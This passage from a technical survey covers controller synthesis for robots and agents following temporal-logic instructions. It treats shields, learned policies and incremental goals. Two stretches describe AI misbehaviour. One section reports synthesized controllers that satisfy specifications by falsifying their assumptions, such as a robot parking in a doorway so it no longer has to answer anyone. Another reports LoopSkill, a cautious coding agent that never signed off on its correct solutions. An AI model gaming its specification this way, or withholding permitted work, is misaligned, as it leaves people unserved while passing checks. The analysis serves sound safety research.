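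If requests clash, the alternating porter keeps serving both doors, while the good-enough porter no longer has to serve anyone. If requests never clash, the good-enough porter does better because it answers everyone at once, while the alternating porter makes some visitors wait a step for no reason. The alternating porter still gets the best possible score, because the score depends on the worst sequence of requests that could occur.

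A simple algorithm tries every combination of relaxed rules, which takes up to 4^n realizability checks for n soft rules. Dimitrova and colleagues instead limit the controller's size, as in bounded synthesis, and use a MaxSAT solver to satisfy all the hard constraints while maximizing the total weight of the soft constraints it satisfies. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* reports a test with a museum guide that needs a key from the staff office but should preferably not disturb the staff. No controller with six states satisfied the hard rules. With eight states allowed, the solver found one in 16 minutes that scored 31 out of 39. Better controllers exist but need more states, and the solver ran out of time with ten allowed.

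Least-violation planning leaves out the opponent. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) describes a planner that takes a map and a list of rules ranked by importance, and looks for a route that keeps as many of the important rules as possible. In *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013), a self-driving golf cart crosses into the oncoming lane to pass a stalled vehicle, then returns to its own lane. For a porter with a reliable timetable of visits, such a planner could choose in advance whom to keep waiting when visits clash, but the plan guarantees nothing if the visitors can change their minds.

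*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) uses this type of planner only as a fallback. An ordinary planner first looks for a path that keeps every rule. The system looks for the least bad breach only if that planner fails, which may happen because other drivers break the rules, the rules are too strict or an assumption is wrong. Since the breach is deliberate, a human safety operator or an automated verifier should approve it.

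### Asking for less rarely costs less

One might expect an agent that settles for less to finish sooner. In the worst case, it usually doesn't:

| Approach | What the agent owes | Does a solution always exist? | Worst case for LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary synthesis | success against every environment | no | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| best-effort | a strategy that no other strictly dominates | yes | 2EXPTIME-complete |
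| good-enough | success on every hopeful sequence | no | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| maximum realizability | the hard rules always, the soft ones as far as possible | if the hard rules are realizable | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| least-violation planning | the best route if nothing interferes | if the map has any route | PSPACE |

Aminof and colleagues prove the bound for best-effort synthesis, and Almagor and Kupferman prove the one for good-enough synthesis. The lower bounds hold because each relaxed problem contains the original one. A best-effort controller obeys the instruction exactly when the instruction is realizable. If an agent could always find such a controller in singly exponential time, it could then model-check the controller and so test realizability faster than the time hierarchy theorem allows. For good-enough synthesis, the formulas that encode a Turing machine's computation make every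 sequence of inputs hopeful, so on those formulas the problem is the same as ordinary synthesis. Maximum realizability contains the original problem because its hard rules alone can be any LTL formula.

A deadline asks for more than "eventually" but often makes the computation easier, because it replaces a liveness property with a safety property. The computation is hard because the agent must act before the environment does and because the instruction is written in a very concise language. The best-effort and good-enough standards change neither condition. Least-violation planning has no opposing environment, so the agent can go down its list of rules and keep each one that some route can obey together with the rules already kept. This takes one path search per rule, which is the same kind of problem as model checking.

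Good-enough realizability is a weaker requirement than ordinary realizability, but it can look harder to decide. When the instruction is given as a deterministic parity automaton, deciding ordinary realizability means solving a parity game, which takes polynomial time with the November 2026 algorithm that Kalai reports. For the good-enough version, *The 2-Token Theorem* (2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm only when the number of priorities is fixed, and otherwise a PSPACE bound.

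Because the bounds are equal, a tool that would spend an hour finding that no winning strategy exists can return a strategy worth using for roughly the same effort. Aminof and colleagues put this in their subtitle as "Doing Your Best Is Not Harder Than Giving Up". For tasks that end, the algorithms need only the simpler automata for finite traces. De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2023), in *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis*, found that the order in which a tool combines its components greatly affects its speed. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) gets much better performance by using the map directly instead of translating it into a formula. *Synthesizing Good-Enough Strategies for LTLf Specifications* reports that an algorithm designed for finite traces is orders of magnitude faster than one that goes through LTL.

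## What can the agent do before the computation finishes?

All the methods so far take some time to return a strategy, and a command often arrives while the agent is still carrying out an earlier one. Suppose the porter robot has been ordered to "check door 1, then check door 2". It has just checked door 1 when the caretaker hears a rattle and calls out, "Check door 1." The robot has a strategy for the first order but none for both together, and conditions in the building keep changing while it computes one.

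### Adding an order in the middle of a task

De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental LTLf Synthesis*, study this situation for tasks that end, which they express in LTLf. They evaluate the old goal from the start of the task and the new goal from the moment it arrives.

The porter needs both parts of that rule. Its check of door 1 still counts towards the old order, so only door 2 remains for that one, but it doesn't count towards the new order because it came before the call. The porter can therefore visit either door first, which helps if it is already halfway to door 2. If it restarted both orders now, it would have to go back to door 1 first. If it counted both from the beginning of the round, it would conclude that it had already obeyed the caretaker.

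The algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent keeps a deterministic automaton for each goal it has accepted, and moves each one forward with every event.
2. When a new goal arrives, it builds an automaton for that goal only.
3. It combines all the automata into one game, which starts from the state that each has reached.
4. It solves the game by searching backwards from the positions where every goal is fulfilled.

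The automaton for the porter's old order has three states ("nothing checked", "door 1 checked" and "done"), and the one for the new order has two. The game has six positions and starts at the one where door 1 counts as checked for the old order but not for the new.

The problem is 2EXPTIME-complete in the size of the goals, since ordinary LTLf synthesis is the special case with an empty history. It is polynomial in the length of the history, because the agent only has to run past events through the automata, so a long history makes the problem hardly any harder.

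An agent could also rewrite the old formula after each event so that it states only what remains to be done. The rewritten formula can be exponentially longer than the original, but De Giacomo and colleagues prove that this doesn't add a third exponential. The smallest automaton for what remains is never larger than the one for the original formula, because the original automaton also works for the remainder if it starts from a later state.

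Their definition and algorithm differ slightly. The definition lets the agent fulfil the goals at different steps, while the game requires one step at which all of them are fulfilled. Given the orders "finish with door 1 open" and "finish with door 1 shut", a robot that opens the door and later shuts it satisfies the definition, but the game reports a conflict. The game's result is the sensible one for a robot that stops when it has finished.

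### How long a new goal takes

De Giacomo and colleagues compared a tool that keeps its automata with one that rewrites the formulas and builds a new automaton from them each time. Each tool had an hour per benchmark, on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, to add as many goals as it could:

| Benchmark | Goals added, automata kept | Goals added, automata rebuilt | Seconds per goal, kept | Seconds per goal, rebuilt |
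|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLANTS-1 | 30 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 9.1 | 155 |
| PLANTS-10 | 15 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 42 | 237 |
| TIREWORLD-1 | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 | 5.5 | 118 |
| TIREWORLD-10 | 12 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 16 | 37 |
| COUNTER-8 | 19 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 15 | 41 |
| COUNTER-9 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | – | – |
| All 37 benchmarks | 892 of 1,230 | 692 of 1,230 | | |

The average times cover only the goals that both tools added, such as the first 19 on PLANTS-1. The goals get longer as the test goes on, so the later ones probably took more time than these averages.

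In COUNTER, the agent maintains a binary counter. The better tool added 19 goals when the counter had eight bits, but with nine bits both tools ran out of time while building the first automaton and added none. Keeping automata saves the agent from repeating work, but building the first one can still take too long.

In PLANTS, the agent has to keep some plants alive for three days, then six, then nine and so on, and it can always succeed by watering them every day. With ten plants, the tool still needed an average of 42 seconds per goal to establish this. A reasoning model might well have guessed the strategy at once, but a checker would still have needed to confirm it.

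### The building does not wait

In these tests the agent alternates between taking one action and adding one goal, so nothing happens in the simulated world during the computation. But a porter that needs 42 seconds for the computation has to do something in the meantime.

The robot can use its old controller to keep carrying out the old order, while recording events to run through the automata later. When the solver finishes, it will have found every position from which the robot can win, so the robot can look up the position it has reached.

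By then, the old controller may have done something that prevents the robot from carrying out the new instruction. Suppose the robot's round ends with locking both doors for the night, and the caretaker has just asked it to let in a courier. After 42 seconds, the doors may be locked. Whether the robot should have paused depends on how the drawbacks of waiting compare with those of acting, which the synthesis algorithm doesn't address.

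If the game's starting position is not a winning one, no strategy guarantees all the goals together. The agent then knows the goals conflict and can keep its old strategy, but the algorithm doesn't determine which goal to give up. De Giacomo and colleagues mention two ways to choose. The agent could look for a largest set of goals that it can guarantee together, which may mean trying exponentially many combinations (1,024 for ten goals). Or someone could rank the goals in advance, and the agent would keep the highest-ranked ones that it can guarantee together.

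When the goals don't conflict, switching to the new strategy never endangers the old goal. The old strategy guarantees that goal until the switch, and the new one, which takes into account everything the agent has already done, guarantees it afterwards.

### Replacing a standing order

A new instruction may also replace the old one. *Live Synthesis* (Finkbeiner, Klein and Metzger, 2021) uses the example of a satellite that relays data from several stations on Mars. If one station fails, the satellite will wait forever for its data, so the operators have to change the satellite's instruction. But they can't just restart the satellite with a new controller, because another station may still be waiting for a reply from the old one.

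Under their rule, the new controller takes over unfinished duties, but the old instruction creates no new ones after the handover. If a visitor pressed the button at door 1 before the porter's instruction changed, the new controller must still open door 1 for that visitor. It doesn't have to open the door for later visitors unless the new instruction says so.

The old prohibitions lapse too. "Never open both doors" is an "always" rule, so it ends at the handover, and the new controller may open both doors unless the new instruction repeats the ban. But "Door 2 stays shut until door 1 opens" carries over if the porter is partway through it, because that duty ends once door 1 has opened. An author who replaces a long list of orders must therefore copy every permanent prohibition into the new list.

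| | Incremental synthesis | Live synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| What the new instruction does | adds to the old one | replaces the old one |
| Unfinished duties | remain | remain |
| Old "always" rules | remain until the task ends | lapse at the handover |
| Language | LTLf, for tasks that end | LTL, for permanent duties |
| Worst case | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

Finkbeiner and colleagues look for a new controller that can take over either after one known history or at any point. The second requirement is stronger because the new controller must be able to take on any set of duties the old one could have left unfinished. A monitor running alongside the old controller can record which duties are unfinished at each moment.

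Researchers tested 21 changes of instruction, nine for robots and twelve for systems such as arbiters. For all nine robot changes and eight of the other twelve, they found a controller that could take over at any moment. Requiring that ability added at most about a second to the computation.

The porter could meet one of the four failures. The old arbiter took turns, and the new instruction also forbade granting anything that nobody had requested. Suppose a visitor pressed the button at door 1 just before the change. The new controller must still open the door for that visitor, but the new instruction counts only requests made from the handover onward, so the visitor's request doesn't count. The robot must therefore either break the new rule by opening the door or fail the visitor by keeping it shut. Two of the four possible sets of outstanding duties allowed a correct handover.

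If the porter keeps its old controller until nobody is waiting, it may never switch, because someone is always waiting when both visitors press their buttons at every step and only one door can open at a time. A better remedy is to change the wording so that requests made before the handover count as requests under the new rule.

### Looking up what is safe

An agent that has not yet worked out how to carry out its latest order can still avoid breaking its permanent prohibitions if it already has a shield, a component that blocks any action after which the agent could no longer guarantee a safety property. In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues proposed shields for hardware designs that are too complex to verify or to synthesize from a full specification.

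Building a shield means solving a safety game in advance and storing the winning positions. When the agent proposes an action, the shield computes which positions could come next and checks whether they are all in the stored set. It allows the action if they are, and otherwise substitutes one that passes the check. This takes very little time because the planning was done when the shield was built.

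The porter robot in the earlier example plans one step at a time and must open each door within three steps of a request. If two visitors press different buttons at step 0, a shield lets the robot stand still at steps 0 and 1 but not at step 2, because both doors would then be due at step 3. So a shield can't freeze the robot whenever there is a problem, because standing still can itself be unsafe.

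Bloem and colleagues tested their method on traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. They planted a bug in the controller. If the last car left the farm road at one particular moment, the highway light turned green without a phase in which both roads had red. The tool took a fraction of a second to produce a shield that corrected any such switch. It needed only the three rules that the lights had to obey, and no information about how the controller worked.

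*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a shield that restricts the actions of an agent learning by trial and error. In one example, a water tank must neither overflow at 100 litres nor run dry. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because 6 more litres could arrive before the valve can close again. Within these limits, the agent is free to learn how to heat the water with as little energy as possible. The game used to compute the shield has 602 positions.

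The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or overrule the agent's choice. Overruling works even if the agent doesn't know the shield exists, so an engineer can add a shield to a finished controller. A shield that overrules the agent during training usually has to stay in place afterward, because the agent may never have learned to avoid the actions the shield corrects.

The guarantee depends on a model of the environment, which can be crude as long as it includes everything that could happen. If 3 litres a second can flow into the tank, a shield built for 2 may let it overflow. Some environments also make certainty impossible. In one test in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent has to cross a slippery floor beside lava, so any step may end badly. The shield there uses the probability of ever touching the lava, and the user sets a threshold.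 The software generates the model from the simulated world with a single command and computes the shield once, before training begins.

### Why a shield cannot make the porter answer

A shield for "answer every request" without a deadline would never block anything, because keeping a door shut for one more step never leads to a losing position. A robot using this shield could therefore break the instruction by waiting forever.

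Another component could overrule the robot and open the door, but it would have to do so at some particular step, in effect enforcing a deadline that the instruction doesn't contain. If the instruction does set a deadline, an ordinary shield can enforce it.

An agent needs a new shield when it receives a new prohibition, even one that is easy to check. Suppose the three-step porter receives the rule "after opening a door, keep both doors shut for one step", perhaps because the air pressure has to settle. The porter can obey both rules by opening door 1 at steps 0, 4, 8 and so on, and door 2 at steps 2, 6, 10 and so on. But it can fail if it keeps the old shield and only checks the new rule before each action. When two visitors press at step 0, the old shield allows the porter to wait until step 2 before opening the first door. The second door is then due at step 3, when the new rule requires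 both doors to stay shut. The correct shield makes the porter open a door by step 1.

The agent can reuse its earlier work. It can start with the moves that both rules allow and then remove those that lead to a dead end, as Filiot and colleagues do when they solve an instruction in parts. This may still take a while, because each new rule can multiply the number of states in the combined automaton, and the bound Bloem and colleagues give for building a shield is exponential in that number. Until the new shield is ready, the agent can block actions that would break the new rule immediately, but it has no protection against moves that make a later breach unavoidable.

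### Learning to follow formulas

A shield limits what the porter does but doesn't specify how to carry out a new order. To handle new orders, some researchers train a neural network in advance to act on any formula it receives. The network's rule for choosing actions is called a policy. LTL2Action, published by Vaezipoor and colleagues in 2021, reads the formula's structure directly and rewrites the formula as events fulfil parts of it. Because of this rewriting, the method only handles tasks that can be completed in finite time.

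*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) trains a policy that also handles instructions that never end. During training, the policy receives random sequences of short assignments, each with something to reach and something to avoid on the way, such as "reach door 1 while avoiding the stairs, then reach door 2". It gets a reward of 1 for completing the sequence, −1 for touching anything it should avoid, and 0 otherwise. A second network learns to estimate how well the policy will do on a given sequence from a given place.

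When a real instruction arrives, the program translates it into a Büchi automaton and lists the paths that reach an accepting state and can keep returning to it forever. Each path gives a sequence of things to reach and avoid. The second network picks the most promising sequence, and the policy follows it until the automaton changes state.

This skips the game between the agent and its environment, but the formula must still be translated into an automaton. The automaton may be large, and the number of paths through it can be exponential in its size. It also includes up to one guess about the future, for example that door 1 will stay open from now on, and the policy decides when to make it. An opponent could wait for the guess and then prove it wrong, but these policies are trained in random environments, whose behavior doesn't depend on the guess.

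Jackermeier and Abate tested DeepLTL, LTL2Action and a third system, GCRL-LTL, on 16 tasks that none of them had been trained on specifically. They trained five copies of each system and ran each copy 500 times per task. The table gives the range of success rates across the tasks in each simulated world:

| World | Tasks | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grid of letters | 5 | 41–79% | 82–100% | 97–100% |
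| robot among coloured zones | 6 | 14–93% | 85–89% | 90–98% |
| plane with overlapping regions | 5 | 7–100% | 0–82% | 86–100% |

DeepLTL did at least as well as the other two on every task. It also usually needed fewer steps, partly because it plans for the whole instruction, while GCRL-LTL completes one part at a time.

When an instruction has no end, a test can only count progress within a finite run, so it can't show that a policy would continue forever. On "keep returning to both the blue zone and the green zone", DeepLTL averaged 4.2 rounds per run and GCRL-LTL averaged 3.1.

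A success rate of 98% is good for a policy that starts acting almost at once, but it still means about 50 failures in 2,500 runs. Jackermeier and Abate note that their method isn't guaranteed to find the policy most likely to succeed, because it also rewards speed. It also treats prohibitions with some flexibility. Avoiding every event that would lead off the chosen path proved too restrictive, so the policy avoids only those that the second network estimates would significantly lower its expected performance, and these estimates can be wrong.

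The policy also can't report that an instruction is unrealizable. If no trace fulfils the formula, the program finds no path through the automaton. But if success depends on events that the robot doesn't control, paths exist, and the policy starts following one. Given the rule that requires the porter to foresee requests, the policy would open and shut the door, and the only sign that anything was wrong might be a low estimate from the second network.

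Later work has made the policies more capable. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) tests longer sequences with more things to avoid. In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate (2025) deal with worlds where several events can happen at once and affect each other, and test their method in a chess-based environment. In a second paper with the same title, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) add a mechanism that lets the policy take future subgoals into account. The evidence for these policies is their success in experiments, whereas a synthesized controller comes with a proof.

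A learned policy can start on a new order immediately, while a shield keeps it from breaking the permanent prohibitions. But the shield doesn't yet cover any prohibition in the new order itself, and the policy complies with those only most of the time.

### A fast reading and a slow one

Orders in ordinary language add a delay of their own, since the agent has to interpret the words before it can act. An early test of this delay is Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination*, first released in 2023. Their agent helps a person in the video game Overcooked, where two cooks have to prepare dishes before the orders expire. It has three parts:

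- A large language model, GPT-3.5, works out what the person means and judges when the command has been fulfilled.
- A smaller model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, chooses the next task, such as chopping a tomato.
- A fixed script turns each task into individual movements.

A small model and a large model receive a command at the same time. The small model acts on the person's exact words until the large one finishes, then switches to the large model's interpretation. If someone asks for chopped tomatoes and later says "one more", the small model may start on the wrong thing before it receives the large model's interpretation of "one".

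Liu and colleagues compared this agent with versions that lacked one of the models. They gave each version ten commands of three types, and counted a command as passed if at least three of five attempts succeeded within a minute:

| Agent | Seconds until it chose a task | Commands with numbers | Hints | Ambiguous commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both models | 1.07 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
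| large model only | 4.16 | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| small model only | 2.30 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

On ambiguous commands, the large model alone did as well as the full agent but took longer, while the small model alone passed fewer than half as many tests. Success on these commands therefore depended on the large model's interpretation. On commands with numbers, the large model alone often interpreted the command correctly but was too slow. The small model alone was also poor at detecting when a command no longer applied. In one test, it kept cooking a soup the person had asked for at the start, long after the order for it had gone.

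Sixty volunteers then played with the agents. On the fastest of the four kitchens, teams with the full agent scored 117 points on average, compared with 71 for the small model alone and 61 for the large one.

These models and their absolute times are long out of date. But quick answers were still much worse than considered ones in Schmitt and colleagues' 2026 tests, where GPT-5.5 solved less than a tenth as many specifications without reasoning as it did at its highest setting. On formal instructions like these, an agent that acts on the quick answer while it waits for the considered one would usually be acting on a wrong answer.

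Acting on a wrong quick reading wastes a tomato in a kitchen game, but it could lead the porter to open a door that should have stayed shut, and somebody may have walked through before the slower interpretation is finished.

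## What are the safety costs of a cheaper interpretation?

A porter that opens a door on a hasty reading has obeyed a different instruction from the one it received. Cheaper methods can also lead an agent to accept an instruction that it can't guarantee, refuse one that it could have obeyed, or answer too late. These failures come from different shortcuts, and some are much harder to notice than others:

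| Failure | Shortcuts that cause it | Would anyone notice? | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| accepting an instruction that the agent can't guarantee | following a learned policy; running a guess without checking it; testing only satisfiability | a broken prohibition, at once but too late; an unmet goal, perhaps never | a model checker, a shield, a warning to a human operator |
| refusing an instruction that it could obey | solving only a stronger formula; limiting the controller's size; stopping at a time limit | people see the refusal but not that it is a mistake | saying "impossible" only with a counterstrategy as proof |
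| obeying an altered instruction | dropping or relaxing rules; changing the assumptions; mistranslating | rarely, since the controller may come with a valid proof | showing the speaker the change first |
| answering too late | insisting on an exact answer | yes, once the moment has passed | a safe default, worked out in advance |

An agent that can't guarantee success may still be useful if it can warn someone in time. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) describes such a controller for systems such as autopilots. It compares the environment's moves with a counterstrategy and, if they match, calls the human operator while a breach is still at least a certain number of steps away. This works only if trouble builds up gradually. If the porter has promised to answer in the same step, two visitors can defeat it by pressing together, and no warning could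 come early enough.

The concern that answers may come too late rests mostly on argument so far. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving ambulance, which must make ethical decisions quickly as well as competently. Stenseke concludes that an agent facing an intractable problem may have to settle for a good enough answer instead of the best one. He bases this conclusion on complexity bounds, not measured delays.

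### The robot that parks in the doorway

The best-studied failure arises when an instruction has the form "if the assumptions hold, then the guarantees hold". Suppose the robot porter can move around and must answer every request, provided that each doorway is clear infinitely often. The doorway sensors react to anything standing there, including the robot. The robot can then park in doorway 1 forever. This violates the assumption GF ¬b1 (doorway 1 is clear infinitely often), so the robot no longer has to answer any requests.

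The robot still obeys its prohibitions. Door 1 stays open because the doorway is occupied, and door 2 stays shut because the two may not be open at once. A visitor at door 2 waits forever, yet a model checker would approve the controller, and a guard watching for forbidden acts would see none. The strict reading of GR(1) doesn't help, because it requires only that the robot keep its step-by-step rules, and the robot already does.

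The robot can also make an assumption fail by doing nothing. An example from Bloem and colleagues, put in the porter's terms, assumes that requests at door 1 keep coming, but that nobody presses again before getting an answer:

GF r1 ∧ G(r1 → X(¬r1 W g1))

W means "until, if ever". If the robot never opens the door, a visitor who respects this rule presses once and never again. Requests then stop, which breaks the other assumption. The strict reading would rule out never opening the door if the robot had to answer at the next step, because the robot would break its own rule before the assumption failed. But if the robot only has to answer eventually, there is no step at which it breaks its rule.

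Synthesis tools do produce such strategies. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, tested a maze in which a robot and a moving obstacle share a passage one cell wide. The robot must keep visiting two corners, and the instruction assumes that the obstacle keeps visiting the other two. The standard tool, slugs, returned a strategy in which the robot parks in the passage or on one of the obstacle's corners. The same happened in every larger maze they built this way.

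An agent that tries small controllers first may find a loophole before it finds the intended behaviour. In the smallest maze, the loophole was a blocking strategy with 10 states, while the intended behaviour took 46 with the method that Majumdar and colleagues propose.

### Closing the loophole in the instruction

An agent can test for the loophole before synthesis. The test removes the agent's rules and gives the agent a goal that nothing can fulfil, GF false. If the agent can still win from a reachable position, it must be able to make an assumption fail. The porter would win this test game from doorway 1. The test takes one more GR(1) computation. Because it ignores the agent's prohibitions, it may also report loopholes that those prohibitions close.

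Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, include this test in software that generates controllers for real robots, and they also inspect each finished strategy. The robots' capabilities, such as motion planning, may fail and need another attempt. One way of stating the assumptions about repeated attempts led to realizable specifications whose strategies entered loops from which the robot could never reach its goal. The inspection checks for such loops, for deadlocks and for breaches of the protocol between the controller and the robot's capabilities. Conner and colleagues prove that it finds every defect of these kinds if it can explore the whole strategy. If it finds one, the software won't build the controller.

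Another remedy is to reword the assumption. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) defines assumptions about the environment so that the agent can't make them false. The porter's assumption would then have to be "people keep leaving the doorway" instead of "the doorway keeps becoming clear".

A program can check a similar condition by swapping the roles and testing whether the environment can fulfil the assumptions whatever the agent does. Bloem and colleagues consider this condition rather strong. It would exclude the reasonable assumption that visitors keep coming but wait for an answer, because visitors can't fulfil it if the robot never opens the door.

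### Leaving the environment a way to succeed

Majumdar and colleagues keep the assumptions and restrict the agent instead. They require the agent's strategy to be non-conflicting, meaning that after every history it allows, the environment can still fulfil its recurring assumptions. A porter that parks permanently in the doorway violates this condition, while one that waits in the corridor satisfies it. No LTL formula can express the condition, because it concerns what remains possible.

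The usual GR(1) algorithm counts a position as winning if an assumption is false there and the agent can keep it false. The new algorithm adds a fourth fixed point inside the other three, so that such a position counts as winning only if some finite series of moves, with the environment's help, leads from there towards the agent's goal. If the robot could reach all its goals on a trace where some assumption fails, the method makes that assumption one of the robot's goals too.

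Majumdar and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds a non-conflicting strategy whenever one exists, and that the bound on symbolic steps is still O(mnN²). (For an algorithm that handles states one at a time, their bound is worse than the usual one.) In their experiments, the new algorithm was about ten times slower:

| Maze (columns × rows) | Usual algorithm, which blocks the obstacle | Non-conflicting algorithm |
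|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 s | 46 states, under 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | 34 states, under 1 s | 1,401 states, 8 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 s | 5,799 states, 201 s |
| 25 × 2 | 94 states, under 1 s | 2,144 states, 4 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 s | 14,259 states, 32 s |

Blocking is an easier task, which explains part of the difference. When Majumdar and colleagues let the obstacle jump over the robot, so that blocking was impossible, the usual algorithm needed 3,926 states and 37 seconds for the 3 × 20 maze, while the new one needed 6,000 states and 163 seconds. They also tried a simpler heuristic that considers only one assumption for each goal. It failed on every maze wider than three columns, even though those mazes all had solutions.

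The non-conflicting condition guarantees only that some way remains open, and the environment may be unable to use it. If the obstacle has to recharge its battery in one corner before it crosses to the other, a non-conflicting robot may still block it.

*Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer, 2015) ranks strategies for full LTL specifications by how far they let both sides succeed. In its example, a firm promises to replace a customer's broken computer, or to repair it and bring free printing supplies, on the assumption that every traffic jam on the way eventually clears. The firm can avoid delivering anything by blocking the road itself, which violates that assumption. It ranks higher if it leaves the road clear and sends a technician, and higher still if it delivers new computers whatever the traffic.

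The 128 possible combinations of such demands reduce to 15 that differ in meaning. The agent follows the highest level it can enforce and moves up if the environment's behaviour later makes a higher one possible. This provably takes at most doubly exponential time, the same worst case as ordinary synthesis.

### When an assumption fails on its own

Sometimes an assumption turns out to be false through no fault of the agent, and someone has to change the instruction. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) studies an arbiter much like the porter. In the porter's terms, the caretaker has a switch, and both doors must stay shut while it is off. The instruction assumes that the switch is always on. Once somebody turns it off, the original controller guarantees nothing.

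An earlier repair method deleted both the false assumption and the rule about the switch. The new instruction was realizable, but it allowed the robot to open doors while the switch was off. Georgescu and colleagues point out a much better repair, which assumes only that the switch comes on again and again (GF a). The robot can keep every original rule by waiting for the switch to come on.

They also mention a third repair, which assumes that the switch is on whenever a door is open:

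G((g1 ∨ g2) → a)

This formally keeps every guarantee, but under the ordinary reading of "if … then" it has the same loophole as the doorway. Suppose the switch stays off forever and a visitor is waiting. If the robot keeps the doors shut, the assumption holds and the robot violates the instruction by not answering, but if it opens a door, the assumption fails and the instruction requires nothing more of it. So every controller that realizes this instruction must then open a door while the switch is off.

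Deleting rules weakened the agent's guarantees in three of five case studies, while the finer search by Georgescu and colleagues preserved all the guarantees in all five. That search went through 4,571 candidate specifications for a mine pump, and they consider the method too slow to use while a system is running. In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, however, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) repair a shield's specification at run time, for the mine pump and an Atari game. Their method weakens goals only when necessary, and they report perfect compliance with the logical rules. Compliance doesn't measure whether the people who wrote the original rules would accept the repaired ones.

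### When doing nothing is unsafe

An agent that is short of time may still break a prohibition if it keeps only its prohibitions and otherwise does nothing. Doing nothing is safe under "never open both doors", but not always under "never leave anyone between the doors for more than ten steps". If someone is inside the airlock and the robot stands still with both doors shut, it breaks the second rule at the eleventh step.

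Bloem and colleagues describe a hypothetical flight-control system designed on the assumption that fewer than 100 planes will arrive at once. When the 101st arrives, the assumption has failed, and a controller that does only what the formula requires may stop serving planes altogether. Serving them a little more slowly would be far better, since they can't stay in the air indefinitely.

An agent can work out in advance where it is safe to do nothing. It assumes it will always do nothing and searches backwards from the trap state for every position from which events could lead there. If it starts outside that set, it can do nothing indefinitely without reaching the trap. The search is easier than solving a game because the agent has no choices left, and it takes time proportional to the number of possible moves.

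Sometimes the agent can't show that any action is safe, including standing still. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) calls a state "stuck" if the shield can't certify any action as safe, even though the state isn't yet unsafe. The shielded agent may then take any action. The paper's proof of a safety bound therefore has to assume that no such states exist.

### Agents that never finish

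When an agent can't keep all its rules, designers often let it drop liveness first. *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2025) notes that robot navigation generally treats safety as a hard constraint and liveness as a soft one. This is sensible because a late robot may still arrive, but nobody can undo a collision. However, once the porter no longer has to answer requests, it can keep both doors shut forever, and no finite record can prove that it has stopped trying to answer them.

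Several robots can get stuck like this even though each follows a sensible rule. *The Combined Problem of Online Task Assignment and Lifelong Path Finding* (2025) describes warehouse robots that stop if their next position is occupied. If some of them form a ring, each waiting for the one in front, they all stop. Their planner looks only one step ahead, so it keeps making the same decision. The remedy is to run an extra search for such rings and then have some of the robots change course.

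Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopSkill*, measured the cost of caution in software agents. Their system moves a programming task forward only if its records of the task, the code, the report and the review all match. They gave it and two simpler systems 20 tasks each, with 30 minutes per task:

| System | Correct code | Final sign-off |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary coding agent | 14 of 20 | not applicable |
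| agent with an independent reviewer | 11 of 19 | not applicable |
| LoopSkill | 7 of 19 | 0 of 19 |

LoopSkill therefore never signed off on the seven correct solutions it produced. The study is small, and Zhao and colleagues cut it from 140 planned runs to 60 after seeing interim results. The gap between LoopSkill and the reviewed agent may be due to chance (p = 0.125). The data also don't show how often LoopSkill would accept bad work, so they measure the correct work its caution held back but not any bad work it stopped.

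Dropping liveness properties first can also remove a duty that protects people. "If there is smoke, eventually ring the alarm" is a liveness property, while "never play music in the lobby" is a safety property. An agent that ranks its rules by logical form would drop the alarm rule and keep the music rule. Adding a deadline, as in "ring the alarm within one step", makes the alarm rule a safety property, so the agent would keep it.

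### A valid proof of the wrong formula

All these remedies start from a formula, which may already be wrong. Suppose the caretaker says, "When the alarm sounds, keep both doors shut until I reset it." A translator writes

alarm → ((¬g1 ∧ ¬g2) W reset)

and forgets the G in front. The formula now applies only to an alarm at step 0. It is realizable, and a model checker will approve a controller that opens doors during every later alarm. A careless human porter might make this mistake once, but the robot can make it every time. A shield built from the same formula wouldn't help.

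If the translator instead includes the G but writes U rather than W, the formula requires the caretaker to reset the alarm eventually. The robot can't ensure that, so the formula is unrealizable, and the robot refuses an instruction it could have obeyed by keeping the doors shut.

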